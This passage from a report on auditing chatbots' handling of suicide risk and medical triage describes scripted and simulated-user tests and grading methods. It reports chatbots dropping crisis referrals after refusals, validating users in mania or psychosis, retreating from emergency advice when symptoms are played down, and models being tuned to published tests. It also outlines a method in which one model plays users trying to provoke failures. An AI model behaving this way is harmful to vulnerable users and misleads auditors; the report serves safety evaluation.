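A scripted dialogue adds turns but keeps the user's lines the same for every chatbot. Nepal and colleagues used one for their study of refused referrals. Clinicians wrote 15 opening messages that disclosed suicidal thoughts at three levels of severity, and each chatbot received every opening ten times. After the refusals, the scripted user changed the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

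The chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply in 99.7% of conversations, so a test of only first replies would have given all 17 chatbots almost full marks. The wide differences described earlier appeared only after the user refused. More differences appeared after the change of subject, when Gemini 3.7 Flash returned to the recommendation in 99% of its conversations and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1%.

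The chatbots that stopped recommending help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. Suicide prevention courses for the public instead teach people to connect someone at risk with help and to ask what is keeping them from seeking it. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked this.

Nepal and colleagues also compared five pairs of consecutive versions. In every pair, the newer version stopped recommending help after fewer refusals, and in the two OpenAI pairs the number fell by about half. This may not be a decline in safety, because the right amount of persistence is still unsettled, but it is a large change in behaviour that an operator could not have seen in the first replies.

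The fixed script makes the comparison fair, but the user it creates is unrealistic, with no age or history, and always declines in the same words. A real person might soften if the chatbot asked what had happened the last time they called a crisis line, but asking can't change a scripted user's response.

### Simulated users

A simulated user can react to what the chatbot writes. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, describe a test of this kind called SIM-VAIL, which works as follows:

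1. Three psychiatrists developed profiles based on five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder, and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment.
2. They paired each vulnerability with six intentions, making 30 profiles. The user might want the chatbot to confirm a distorted belief, approve or help with a risky plan, offer reassurance that makes it easier to avoid a problem, become a close companion, agree that symptoms are trivial, or admire an extreme state of mind.
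3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user. Its instructions were to stay in character and try to bring about a safety failure, without asking outright for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime.
4. Each simulated user had three separate conversations with each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, which made 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed.
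5. Automated graders scored every conversation and every turn from 1 to 10 on measures that included 13 related to mental health.

The pairings matter because the risk of a reply depends on the user. For example, a user with mania may have hardly slept for three nights and want to put their savings into a new business. A chatbot that praises their energy and helps with the plan is doing what many users would want, but each encouraging reply strengthens the state of mind that is putting this user in danger. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that risk was highest when ordinary support reinforced the user's particular vulnerability, as it does here. Replies were much less concerning when simulated users without a mental health problem approached the chatbots with the same six intentions.

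Chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania. On the overall measure of concerning behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.0, followed by GPT-5 with 3.0, and Grok 4 had the worst. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, though Grok was an exception. This is compatible with the decline in persistence that Nepal and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things and a chatbot can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

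Since Claude models had played the users and graded the answers, the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot's score in the original test. However, those other scores came from Claude graders, so they aren't strictly comparable with the new one.

The chatbots' replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most quickly with users who had mania or psychosis. Some conversations went wrong early and stayed that way, while others worsened gradually, recovered, or never went wrong. The researchers took about 500 conversations that had gone wrong, replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's scores were about 0.4 points lower than when the original reply stayed in place. This modest improvement from changing one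 message is a reason for auditors to report the turn at which a conversation first went wrong.

To validate the method, 27 licensed doctors in Britain and the United States rated 375 exchanges, each consisting of one user message and the chatbot's reply. Of the user messages they rated, they found that 44% seemed genuine, another 36% were broadly plausible, and only 1% were clearly artificial. The doctors' ratings of the replies agreed with the automated scores at least as well as they agreed with one another, though both levels of agreement were only moderate.

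This evidence is useful but weaker than "clinically validated" implies. Only ten of the 27 doctors stated a specialty or said they had none, and none of the ten was a psychiatrist. The doctors also saw only single exchanges, so they couldn't judge whether a whole conversation unfolded as it would with a real patient. A psychiatrist scored 270 whole conversations and agreed more closely with the automated grader, but had helped write the profiles.

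SIM-VAIL scores can help identify which users a chatbot handles badly and at what point in the conversation. They do not show how often ordinary users receive bad replies, because the simulated users were trying to provoke such replies.

Tests with simulated users have found a similar weakness in advice about physical illness. *SIM-UT* (2026) reports on more than 5,000 conversation turns in several languages with triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma. The chatbots at first correctly identified emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in children, but they tended to back down when the simulated user played the symptoms down, for instance by writing that the bleeding had nearly stopped or that the hospital was hard to reach. Operators are unlikely to learn of this failure from users' ratings, because people tend to rate a reply more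 highly when it agrees with them.

### Human participants

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help real people make medical decisions. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in Britain between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions a good answer might mention.

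Participants imagined they were the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with simulated users.

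| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Simulated users using the same models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important facts. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often failed to include it in their final answers. On average a chatbot suggested 2.2 conditions, of which only a third were relevant, and users were hardly any better than chance at picking the right ones. When two users described the symptoms of a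 brain bleed in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

An auditor who tested only the models would have missed most of this. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict users' success either. In several cases, a model got over 80% of the questions on a topic right, while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario.

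The three models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better alone. It is less clear whether people would do better using them, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models. A Chinese trial that finished in July 2025 may help answer the question. Its registry entry, reproduced in Syfrah (2025), describes 6,360 adults judging a medical scenario before and after using either DeepSeek or a search engine, but lists no results.

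*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, offers a possible remedy for part of the problem. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 people described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information before settling on a diagnosis. Those four were about 28% more accurate on average, judged against diagnoses that some participants had received from a clinician.

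These results suggest that chatbots can get much of the information that users leave out. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses, not what people decided to do after reading it. Their study doesn't overturn the Oxford result, because many of Bean and colleagues' participants went wrong even after the chatbot had mentioned the right condition.

An operator could afford to repeat the Oxford study. At £2.25 each, the participants' fees came to about £3,000, though doctors' time and ethical review would add to that. Time is a bigger obstacle, because collecting the data took nearly eight weeks and large operators release several models a year. The participants were also acting, and someone with real chest pain may read less carefully, or may describe the pain better because they can feel it. It would be hard to justify asking suicidal people to test a chatbot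 that might fail them, so an auditor has to rely much more on scripts and simulation for conversations about suicide.

### How far to trust a simulated user

The Oxford results also show the danger of replacing people with simulated users. The simulated patients did much better than the humans, and their results varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right care in either all ten attempts or none. Their success in a scenario only weakly predicted whether people would choose the right care, and was unrelated to whether people would name a relevant condition.

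Studies outside medicine have also found that simulated users differ from real ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several in which language models played users who were too predictable, cooperative and well organised. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and scored both on their resemblance to real users, from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76 and the humans 92.7. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports that 24 simulators, tested on coding and writing tasks, missed some common human behaviours and produced others that real users did not show.

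This is consistent with the doctors' judgment that SIM-VAIL's messages were realistic. Each message can sound like a real person even if the simulated users as a group are more alike, more articulate and more patient than the public. If an auditor wants to find failures, one plausible user who gets a dangerous reply is enough, because the operator can read the conversation and fix the fault. Estimating how often failures happen requires simulated users who make the same mistakes as real ones, and equally often.

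An auditor could check this by running a small study with people, using the same scenarios as the simulation. If the simulated users succeed where the people fail, the auditor shouldn't report the simulated success rate as a prediction of what the public will experience. Training the simulator on real messages may help, but *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) warns that the choice of training data may affect both how the simulated users behave and what testers conclude about the chatbot.

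### Real conversations

Real conversations contain the misspellings, half-told stories and abrupt changes of subject that other methods have to imitate. Researchers at Slingshot AI, for example, studied 20,000 conversations with the company's own chatbot. Important conversations are hard to find because a random sample will contain very few users who express suicidal intent. Software can search for more, but it will tend to find plain statements and overlook hints.

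Records of conversations rarely show whether the advice was right. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* draws on 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker. The logs record the user's age, sex and symptoms, the recommended level of care, and what the user intended to do next. An auditor can't tell from those details what was wrong with the user or whether they got care in time.

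Before a release, real conversations are more useful as material for scripts and profiles than as messages to replay to the new version. Replaying the user's side of an old conversation works for the first message, but by the fourth the user may be answering a question that the new chatbot never asked. An auditor can base scripts and profiles on what people write without copying anyone's words.

### What most tests leave out

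California's audits are meant to protect children, but much of the research described here concerns adults or users of no stated age. Bean and colleagues recruited only adults, and Nepal and colleagues' scripted user has no stated age. A language model can play a 14-year-old, but it may write the way adults imagine teenagers write. Clinicians who work with young people could at least reject the most unconvincing attempts.

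Languages need separate tests, too. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tested a general-purpose model on symptoms described in Japanese. The model persistently underrated urgent symptoms, even with settings that made its answers more repeatable. Translating an English script is a start, but people describe distress in idioms that a translator may replace with plainer wording. Dialects within a language also need separate tests, but neither Nepal and colleagues nor Weilnhammer and colleagues varied them.

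People may also disclose danger indirectly. The user in Nepal and colleagues' study mentioned suicidal thoughts in the opening message, which probably helped produce the nearly perfect first replies. A harder test would have the user hint at the danger while talking about something else, as some simulated users in VERA-MH do. The auditor could vary how plain the hint is and how late it comes, then report when the chatbot stops detecting it.

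Ten turns is also a short conversation. Adam Raine confided in ChatGPT over several months, according to his parents' complaint. Some chatbots keep information from earlier sessions, so they may have a record that a user who seems cheerful today described a suicide attempt last week. Weilnhammer et al. and Nepal et al. both tested models through programming interfaces, which left out the memory that a consumer app may keep. To test that memory, an auditor would have to build up an account's history over many sessions, then check whether the chatbot uses it well.

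Covering every combination quickly becomes impractical. SIM-VAIL runs 90 conversations per chatbot. Adding four more languages, a second age group, and versions with and without memory would raise that to 1,800, and longer conversations would each cost more. An auditor could instead test a varied sample of combinations, run more conversations wherever failures appear, and list in the report the user groups the test did not cover.

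### Why public tests wear out

A published test becomes less informative over time. Its questions and answers can end up in the text that companies use to train new models, and a company can also tune a model until it scores well. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that this tuning may be deliberate or unintentional. Even picking the best-scoring of several versions fits the chatbot to the test. The score then rises, but the chatbot may not get better at helping users whose problems the test doesn't cover.

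Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios so that they could not have been in the models' training data. They then published the full texts, as good scientific practice requires, so the scenarios may be in the training data of later models. Auditors can detect this by writing new cases of the same difficulty and comparing the scores. If a chatbot does much better on the old cases, they were probably in its training data.

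Simulated users stay useful as tests for longer because they write new messages in every conversation. But an operator can still train its chatbot against published profiles, and Weilnhammer and colleagues have released theirs along with the software. An auditor who wants a surprise test has to keep at least some profiles private. Even private test items reach the operator's computers when the auditor first uses them, so the auditor needs either a steady supply of new ones or an enforceable promise that the operator won't save them for training.

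If test items are kept private, outsiders can't check whether the test is fair. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could examine how format affected ChatGPT Health's miss rate only because Ramaswamy and colleagues had released their cases and data. They also asked a doctor to review 15 disputed answers, and the doctor's own view of the right level of care matched the original standard on only six. If the test were secret, an operator that failed might complain of these faults, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it was right.

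A reasonable compromise is for the auditor to publish the method, the marking criteria and some sample conversations immediately, and the remaining items when it retires them. Independent clinicians could review the private items before then under a confidentiality agreement. Even so, a faulty item might delay a chatbot's release, or let a dangerous chatbot through, months before the public could see the item's flaw.

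## Grading the answers

Clinicians can grade the transcripts of test conversations, but they are slow and expensive. An automated grader can grade thousands of answers, but an auditor first has to check whether its grades are reliable. This is hard because clinicians often disagree about the right grade.

### Turning an answer into a mark

A rubric is a written list of questions that graders answer about a chatbot's reply, with rules for turning their answers into a mark. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her husband checks her phone and has started locking the front door when he goes out. If graders have to judge only whether the reply was safe, one may pass it because it was kind and gave a helpline number, while another may fail it because the chatbot never asked whether she was in danger that evening. They would have much less to disagree about if the question were "Did the chatbot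 ask whether she is safe now?"

VERA-MH, the suicide-risk evaluation, now uses up to 35 questions of this kind, mostly yes-or-no. Belli and colleagues explain that the questions run from the most serious fault to the least because the worst fault sets the rating on each dimension. The grader stops at the first fault it finds, gives a rating of "High Potential for Harm" or "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", and moves on to the next dimension. A chatbot earns "Best Practice" on a dimension only if the grader finds no fault. Raising an alarm about a user who shows no sign of risk counts as suboptimal, so the rubric also catches some errors of excessive caution.

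*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) averages the marks instead. Its rubric has 47 items, most of which earn one point for yes, half a point for partly and nothing for no. Eleven items cover how well the chatbot explored a risk. A chatbot that did nine of those things fully and one partly, but never asked the woman whether she was safe, would score 86 out of 100 on them. Under VERA-MH's rule, it would get the lowest rating for that omission alone.

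Averages are useful for comparing chatbots, but an auditor who uses them should also count the worst faults separately. VERA-MH's rule also has a drawback, because two graders who differ on a single question can give the same conversation opposite ratings.

### Training and blinding the graders

Six clinicians, some still in training, marked transcripts for K-Bench. Each first marked five practice transcripts, and the researchers went through the results with them individually. The six clinicians who marked VERA-MH's conversations were also trained in marking, and the researchers measured their agreement after every 30 conversations to check whether their standards had drifted.

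Three of those clinicians marked each VERA-MH conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot had taken part. A grader who distrusts a company may mark its chatbot more harshly if they know which one it is. Even with the name hidden, someone who uses a chatbot every day may recognise its style. In an audit, graders also shouldn't see one another's marks, or the automated grader's, until they have submitted their own.

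### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers to which two graders give the same mark. It is misleading when failures are rare, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave out the same number of passes and failures at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two clinicians mark the same 100 answers:

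| | Clinician B passes | Clinician B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A passes | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| Clinician A fails | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Two clinicians grade the same 100 answers, and each fails five, with two in common. They agree on 94 answers, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.94. By chance, both would pass 0.95 × 0.95 of the answers and both would fail 0.05 × 0.05, so the expected agreement, p_e, is 0.905. Cohen's kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), which is 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37. It is low despite the 94% agreement because both clinicians passed most answers and would have agreed on most of them by chance. If each had failed half the answers, the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

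Kappa is unstable when failures are rare. If the clinicians had agreed on three of their five failures instead of two, kappa would have risen to 0.58. An auditor should therefore publish the whole table, which has only four numbers and shows how few failures kappa is based on.

Researchers also use two measures related to kappa. Krippendorff's alpha can handle three or more graders, and the intraclass correlation suits numerical scales. On both, 1 again means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean very little agreement.

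### How far clinicians disagree

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether each of more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations was desirable. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI called "fair".

That is raw agreement, and its meaning depends on how many responses the clinicians judged undesirable. If they judged half undesirable, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they judged a fifth undesirable, chance would produce 68% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the share judged undesirable.

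In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. An automated grader scored the new model 91% compliant with OpenAI's policies on more than 1,000 hard conversations on that subject, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. The two results can't confirm each other because they compare the new model with different predecessors. OpenAI didn't say how often the automated grader agreed with the clinicians.

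Other researchers have found much worse agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 chatbot responses on eight factors. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually want as a minimum. Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, where an auditor needs it most, and best on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. On one factor, the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict.

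The psychiatrists rated the answers carefully, and in interviews each described a coherent approach: one put safety first, another gave priority to keeping the person engaged, and the third paid most attention to the person's culture. A reply that urges a user to call a crisis line immediately may seem responsible to the first and dismissive to the second. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that none of the experts holds. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such disagreement is in the profession, but their ratings show that shared training and instructions don't guarantee agreement.

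### What a pass mark means when experts differ

With a single grader, the choice of grader can decide whether a chatbot is released. Suppose an auditor allows at most 12 failures in 100 answers. One clinician fails 10, so the chatbot passes. A second clinician who agrees with the first on 75 of the 100 answers, about the rate OpenAI reported, must fail between 15 and 35, so the chatbot would not pass.

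A panel of three gives steadier results because a majority rating depends less on any one person. But the majority rating doesn't show how close the vote was. In VERA-MH's validation study, all three clinicians gave the same rating 75% of the time, and nearly all the rest were two-to-one splits.

For K-Bench, two of the researchers adjudicated ties and conflicting ratings by checking them against the transcript and the rubric before setting the final mark. An adjudicator in an audit would have great power over close cases, so they should be independent of the operator and explain their decisions in writing.

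Narrower questions probably do the most to help graders agree. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial of VERA-MH, in which pairs of clinicians gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time. Their training had been brief and the rating options were unclear. After the team rewrote the rubric and trained a new group properly, alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, reached 0.77.

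That improvement shows that the rubric had become clear, but a clear rubric can still be wrong. If the rubric requires a direct question about suicidal thoughts, a clinician who would rather build trust first will still mark the chatbot down for not asking. The disagreement that Jafari and colleagues found remains, but whoever wrote the rubric has already decided which view the grades will follow.

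The auditor should therefore also report the share of answers on which the graders disagreed, and the chatbot's result under the strictest and the most lenient grader. If it passes under both, the disagreement doesn't affect the outcome. If it passes under only one, a regulator might reasonably block the release over answers that every grader failed, and require the operator to respond to those that only some failed.

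### VERA-MH, from first draft to validation

Spring Health's staff designed VERA-MH with practising clinicians and suicide prevention experts, released a draft in October 2025 and took public comments for 60 days. The current version has 100 simulated users. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and ten at no risk, and they differ in age, isolation, access to care and how openly they disclose their thoughts. Language models wrote parts of their biographies, and clinicians checked the results. The designers left out race and withheld the users' names from the model playing them, because the model might have relied on stereotypes.

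Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations of up to 30 turns with each simulated user. With two automated graders, this produces about 2,000 ratings and costs roughly $220 per chatbot, so an operator could afford to run the test before every release.

The first automated grader was far too generous. It gave "Best Practice" in 88% of its ratings, against 46% for clinicians. The clinicians chose the worst rating, then called "Actively Damaging", 7% of the time, and the grader never did. The team revised the rubric and the grader, then tested them on 90 new conversations. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports the results:

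| Comparison | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 0.77 |
| Automated grader with the clinicians' majority (four models tried) | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| Clinicians with one another, counting GPT-4o as an extra rater | 0.76 |
| The four automated graders with one another | 0.78 |
| One automated grader with itself, over five runs | 0.92 to 0.98 |

The third row is a fairer comparison than the second, and it suggests that GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians about as well as another clinician from the same group would have. In the second row, automated graders seem to match or beat the clinicians, but a competent grader will usually agree with a majority vote more than with any one colleague, because the vote evens out individual slips.

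An auditor should pay more attention to the serious faults that the automated graders missed. The four graders missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that the majority of clinicians rated "High Potential for Harm". Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed the most, even though it had the highest overall agreement with the majority (measured by alpha), so an auditor who chose a grader by alpha alone would have picked the one most likely to miss a dangerous conversation.

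Agreement was also lower for users at less than imminent risk and for those who disclosed less, though the samples were small. A chatbot is most likely to miss something in these conversations. The simulated users often failed to follow their instructions about how much to disclose, and clinicians judged their openness to be as intended in only 37% of ratings. The study covered ten adult users, so its figures may not hold for the current hundred.

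The results for individual chatbots are less informative than the validation. In the 2025 draft, GPT-5 received more "Best Practice" ratings than Claude Opus or Claude Sonnet on all five dimensions, but those ratings came from an early version of the grader. The validation study used conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In half of these conversations, the automated grader found a high potential for harm because the chatbot hadn't confirmed whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. The 2026 paper reports a grid of 20 percentages for each of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, which makes them hard to rank.

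### A test from a company with a product to sell

Spring Health sells mental health care to employers and health plans, and has its own AI product. In *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, Mathew, the company's chief product officer, reports that this product scored 76 out of 100 on VERA-MH, then 82 after the company fixed a weakness the test had revealed. He also says it outperformed general-purpose chatbots. Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) urges employers and policymakers to require the test when they adopt AI.

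Spring Health wrote the standard, sells a product that does well on it, and wants customers and governments to insist on it. Everyone who wrote the validation study worked for the company and held equity in it, and the company also employed all six clinicians. The researchers acknowledge that sharing a workplace may have made the clinicians agree more than outsiders would.

None of this shows that VERA-MH is a bad test. The code, the conversations and the clinicians' ratings are public, so a rival can look for bias, and it is legitimate to use a test to find and fix weaknesses. But a company's idea of good care can shape a rubric without anyone intending it. VERA-MH gives a chatbot a higher score for guiding users to human care, and Spring Health's product refers users to the company's own clinicians. The single score is also awkward, because Belli and colleagues had written in 2025 that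 reducing safety to one score would be "unwise".

Before a law relies on VERA-MH, clinicians with no tie to Spring Health should repeat the validation, and an independent body should control changes to the rubric. The validation study warns against using the test as "a comprehensive certification".

### K-Bench

K-Bench uses 200 simulated users. Some present no risk, and the others bring up suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, sometimes several at once. Vowels and colleagues tested 33 models, in 125 combinations of model and settings, in conversations of up to 20 turns.

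At least three clinicians marked each of 151 transcripts. Any two of them gave the same mark on 89.4% of items, and the automated grader, GPT-4o, matched their consensus on 94.2%. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the grader applied the rubric more consistently than individual clinicians did. But they too compare how often two individuals agree with how often the grader agrees with a consensus, which favours the grader. The 94.2% figure also appears to include transcripts used to tune the grader's instructions.

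Both figures are raw percentages, with no kappa to correct for chance agreement. The grader matched the consensus every time on the items about clinical judgement, but the models averaged 99.8 out of 100 on those items, so nearly every mark was good. If the clinicians' transcripts were similarly one-sided, a grader that gave full marks to everything would have done almost as well. Outsiders can't calculate kappa because Vowels and colleagues keep the clinicians' ratings and the conversations private to stop companies from training on the test.

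Agreement was lower on harder questions. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating for the severity of suicide risk 66% of the time, and the grader matched their consensus 78% of the time. For exploring a risk, the figures were 82% and 87%. The test is therefore least reliable on severity, where the models' scores also differed most, ranging from 22 to 93.

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 98.96, and Claude Fable 5 led on the items about risk, with 96.11. OpenAI's models took seven of the top ten places overall. An OpenAI model also played the user, and another run of the same model graded the answers. The ranking may be a coincidence, and less than half a point separated the top ten, but an auditor would want to repeat the grading with another company's model. Kivira Health, a British company, paid for K-Bench's engineering, and Kivira's chief technology officer is one of the two lead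 authors.

### How automated graders go wrong

Automated graders can score an answer on its appearance rather than its quality. Early research found that they favoured longer answers, according to *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), though a later study with criteria written for each question found no such bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that automated ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with the length of the replies, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings of the same replies.

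A warm tone may mislead graders in the same way, particularly in mental health, where warmth is part of a good answer. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared four automated graders with people on 1,000 conversations and found that the graders' scores broadly followed the human ratings but were higher. A rubric can reduce this risk by scoring warmth separately from safety, as VERA-MH and K-Bench do.

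A model used as a grader may also favour answers from models in its own family. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) explains that models from one family often share training data and gaps in knowledge, so a grader may miss an error it would have made itself. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that graders prefer text that is familiar to them, whichever model wrote it. Choosing a grader from another company is sensible, but it may not remove this bias entirely.

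Omissions are difficult for a different reason, which is that a grader can notice a missing warning only by knowing that it belonged in the answer. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* treats it as an open question whether automated graders can match clinicians at this. VERA-MH addresses the problem with questions about particular omissions, such as whether the chatbot failed to give a crisis line. Even so, GPT-4o was more often too lenient than too harsh in grading failures to confirm a risk, though it was more often too harsh in grading failures to guide users to human care. Questions about known omissions also can't catch ones that nobody foresaw, just as HealthBench's criteria let through errors its physicians hadn't expected.

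Repeating the grading doesn't reveal these faults. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) notes that consistent scores may reflect a consistent error, and calls the lack of bias testing the field's largest gap. Using several graders from different companies can offset their individual biases, but not a bias they all share. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that such a bias could change which chatbot ranks highest, even if overall agreement is high.

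### Checking the grader against people

People can check an automated grader by marking some of the same answers without seeing its marks. Nepal and colleagues did this in their study of refused referrals. Their grader, Grok 4.3, coded more than 41,000 replies for features such as whether the chatbot asked about the user's safety. A researcher independently coded 100 of those replies, chosen at random within groups. The team dropped every feature with a kappa of 0.60 or lower. On the remaining ten, the researcher and the grader agreed 91% of the time, with kappas from 0.68 to 0.88.

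Dropping the unreliable features was good practice, and few studies do it. But with only one human coder, the study couldn't measure whether two people would have agreed. The 100 replies also came only from the first 11 chatbots tested, so the check didn't cover the six newer ones. VERA-MH's results suggest that a grader's agreement with humans can vary with the chatbot being graded. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' majority was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 on those with Gemini 3.

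An auditor would need a larger check, with at least two clinicians and new answers from the version under audit. A random sample would contain few failures, so the auditor should sample separately from the answers the grader failed and those it passed. The passed answers are especially important because they include any failures the grader missed. The sample should include long and short answers, warm and blunt ones, and answers from more than one model family, so that the clinicians' marks can be used to check for patterns in the grader's errors, such as passing dangerous answers more often when they are long.

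The auditor should report the grader's misses and false alarms separately for each subject and language, and can use them to correct its estimate of the chatbot's failure rate. If the grader misses too many dangerous answers about suicide, clinicians should mark that part of the test, even if the grader is good enough for the rest.

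## From a sample of answers to a verdict

After grading, the auditor has a count, such as 3 failures in 300 conversations. The verdict has to cover millions of conversations that nobody tested, so the auditor must work out how high the true failure rate could be, then decide whether that is low enough.

### What a clean result rules out

A chatbot that gets through 300 test conversations about suicide without a failure may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Higher rates would make that result even less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n after n independent conversations with no failures.

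A low percentage can still mean many people. The table applies the bound to the 1.2 million people who, by OpenAI's figure, express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT each week. It assumes each person has one conversation.

| Test conversations, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3.3% | 40,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 12,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,200 |
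| 30,000 | 0.01% | 120 |

The last column gives an upper limit, not a prediction, and it holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that without evidence linking test conversations to real ones, a test with no failures puts no limit on failures in real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts resembled one another over three times as closely as they resembled the queries.

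Even so, a fairly small test is good at ruling out common failures. By Kaur's calculation, a model that fails 1% of the time has a 0.5% chance of passing all 520 prompts. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance, so a clean result is weak evidence against failures that rare.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good chatbots. Allowing a few failures in a larger sample is fairer, and no easier on a chatbot that fails 1% of the time:

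| True failure rate | Chance of passing if the rule allows no failures in 300 | Chance of passing if the rule allows five failures in 1,050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | Over 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 57% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |

At VERA-MH's cost of about $1.10 a conversation, the larger test would cost roughly $1,150. The auditor has to fix the number of conversations in advance, because otherwise someone could stop the test after a lucky run or extend it after an unlucky one.

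### Choosing the right denominator

A failure rate also depends on which conversations the auditor includes in the denominator. In their audit of 20,000 real conversations with Slingshot AI's chatbot, Stamatis and colleagues found three in which a user disclosed self-harm and received no crisis resources. Those three are 0.015% of all the conversations, 0.38% of the 800 that an automated judge had flagged, and 3.75% of the 80 in which clinicians confirmed a risk that the company's safety software had missed. They report the 0.38% rate.

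Stamatis and colleagues also had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot gave crisis resources in all six. The researchers apply the rule of three to all 600 conversations and report an upper bound of 0.5% on the miss rate. But the chatbot could miss someone at risk only in those six conversations, and six successes are compatible with a miss rate of 39%. A regulator needs hundreds of conversations with people at risk to measure how often the chatbot misses them.

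### When test conversations repeat

The rule of three assumes independent conversations, and repeated runs of one simulated user are not independent. If a chatbot handles a profile well once, it will probably do so again. SIM-VAIL, the test with simulated psychiatric vulnerabilities, runs 30 profiles three times each on every chatbot. The standard adjustment is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

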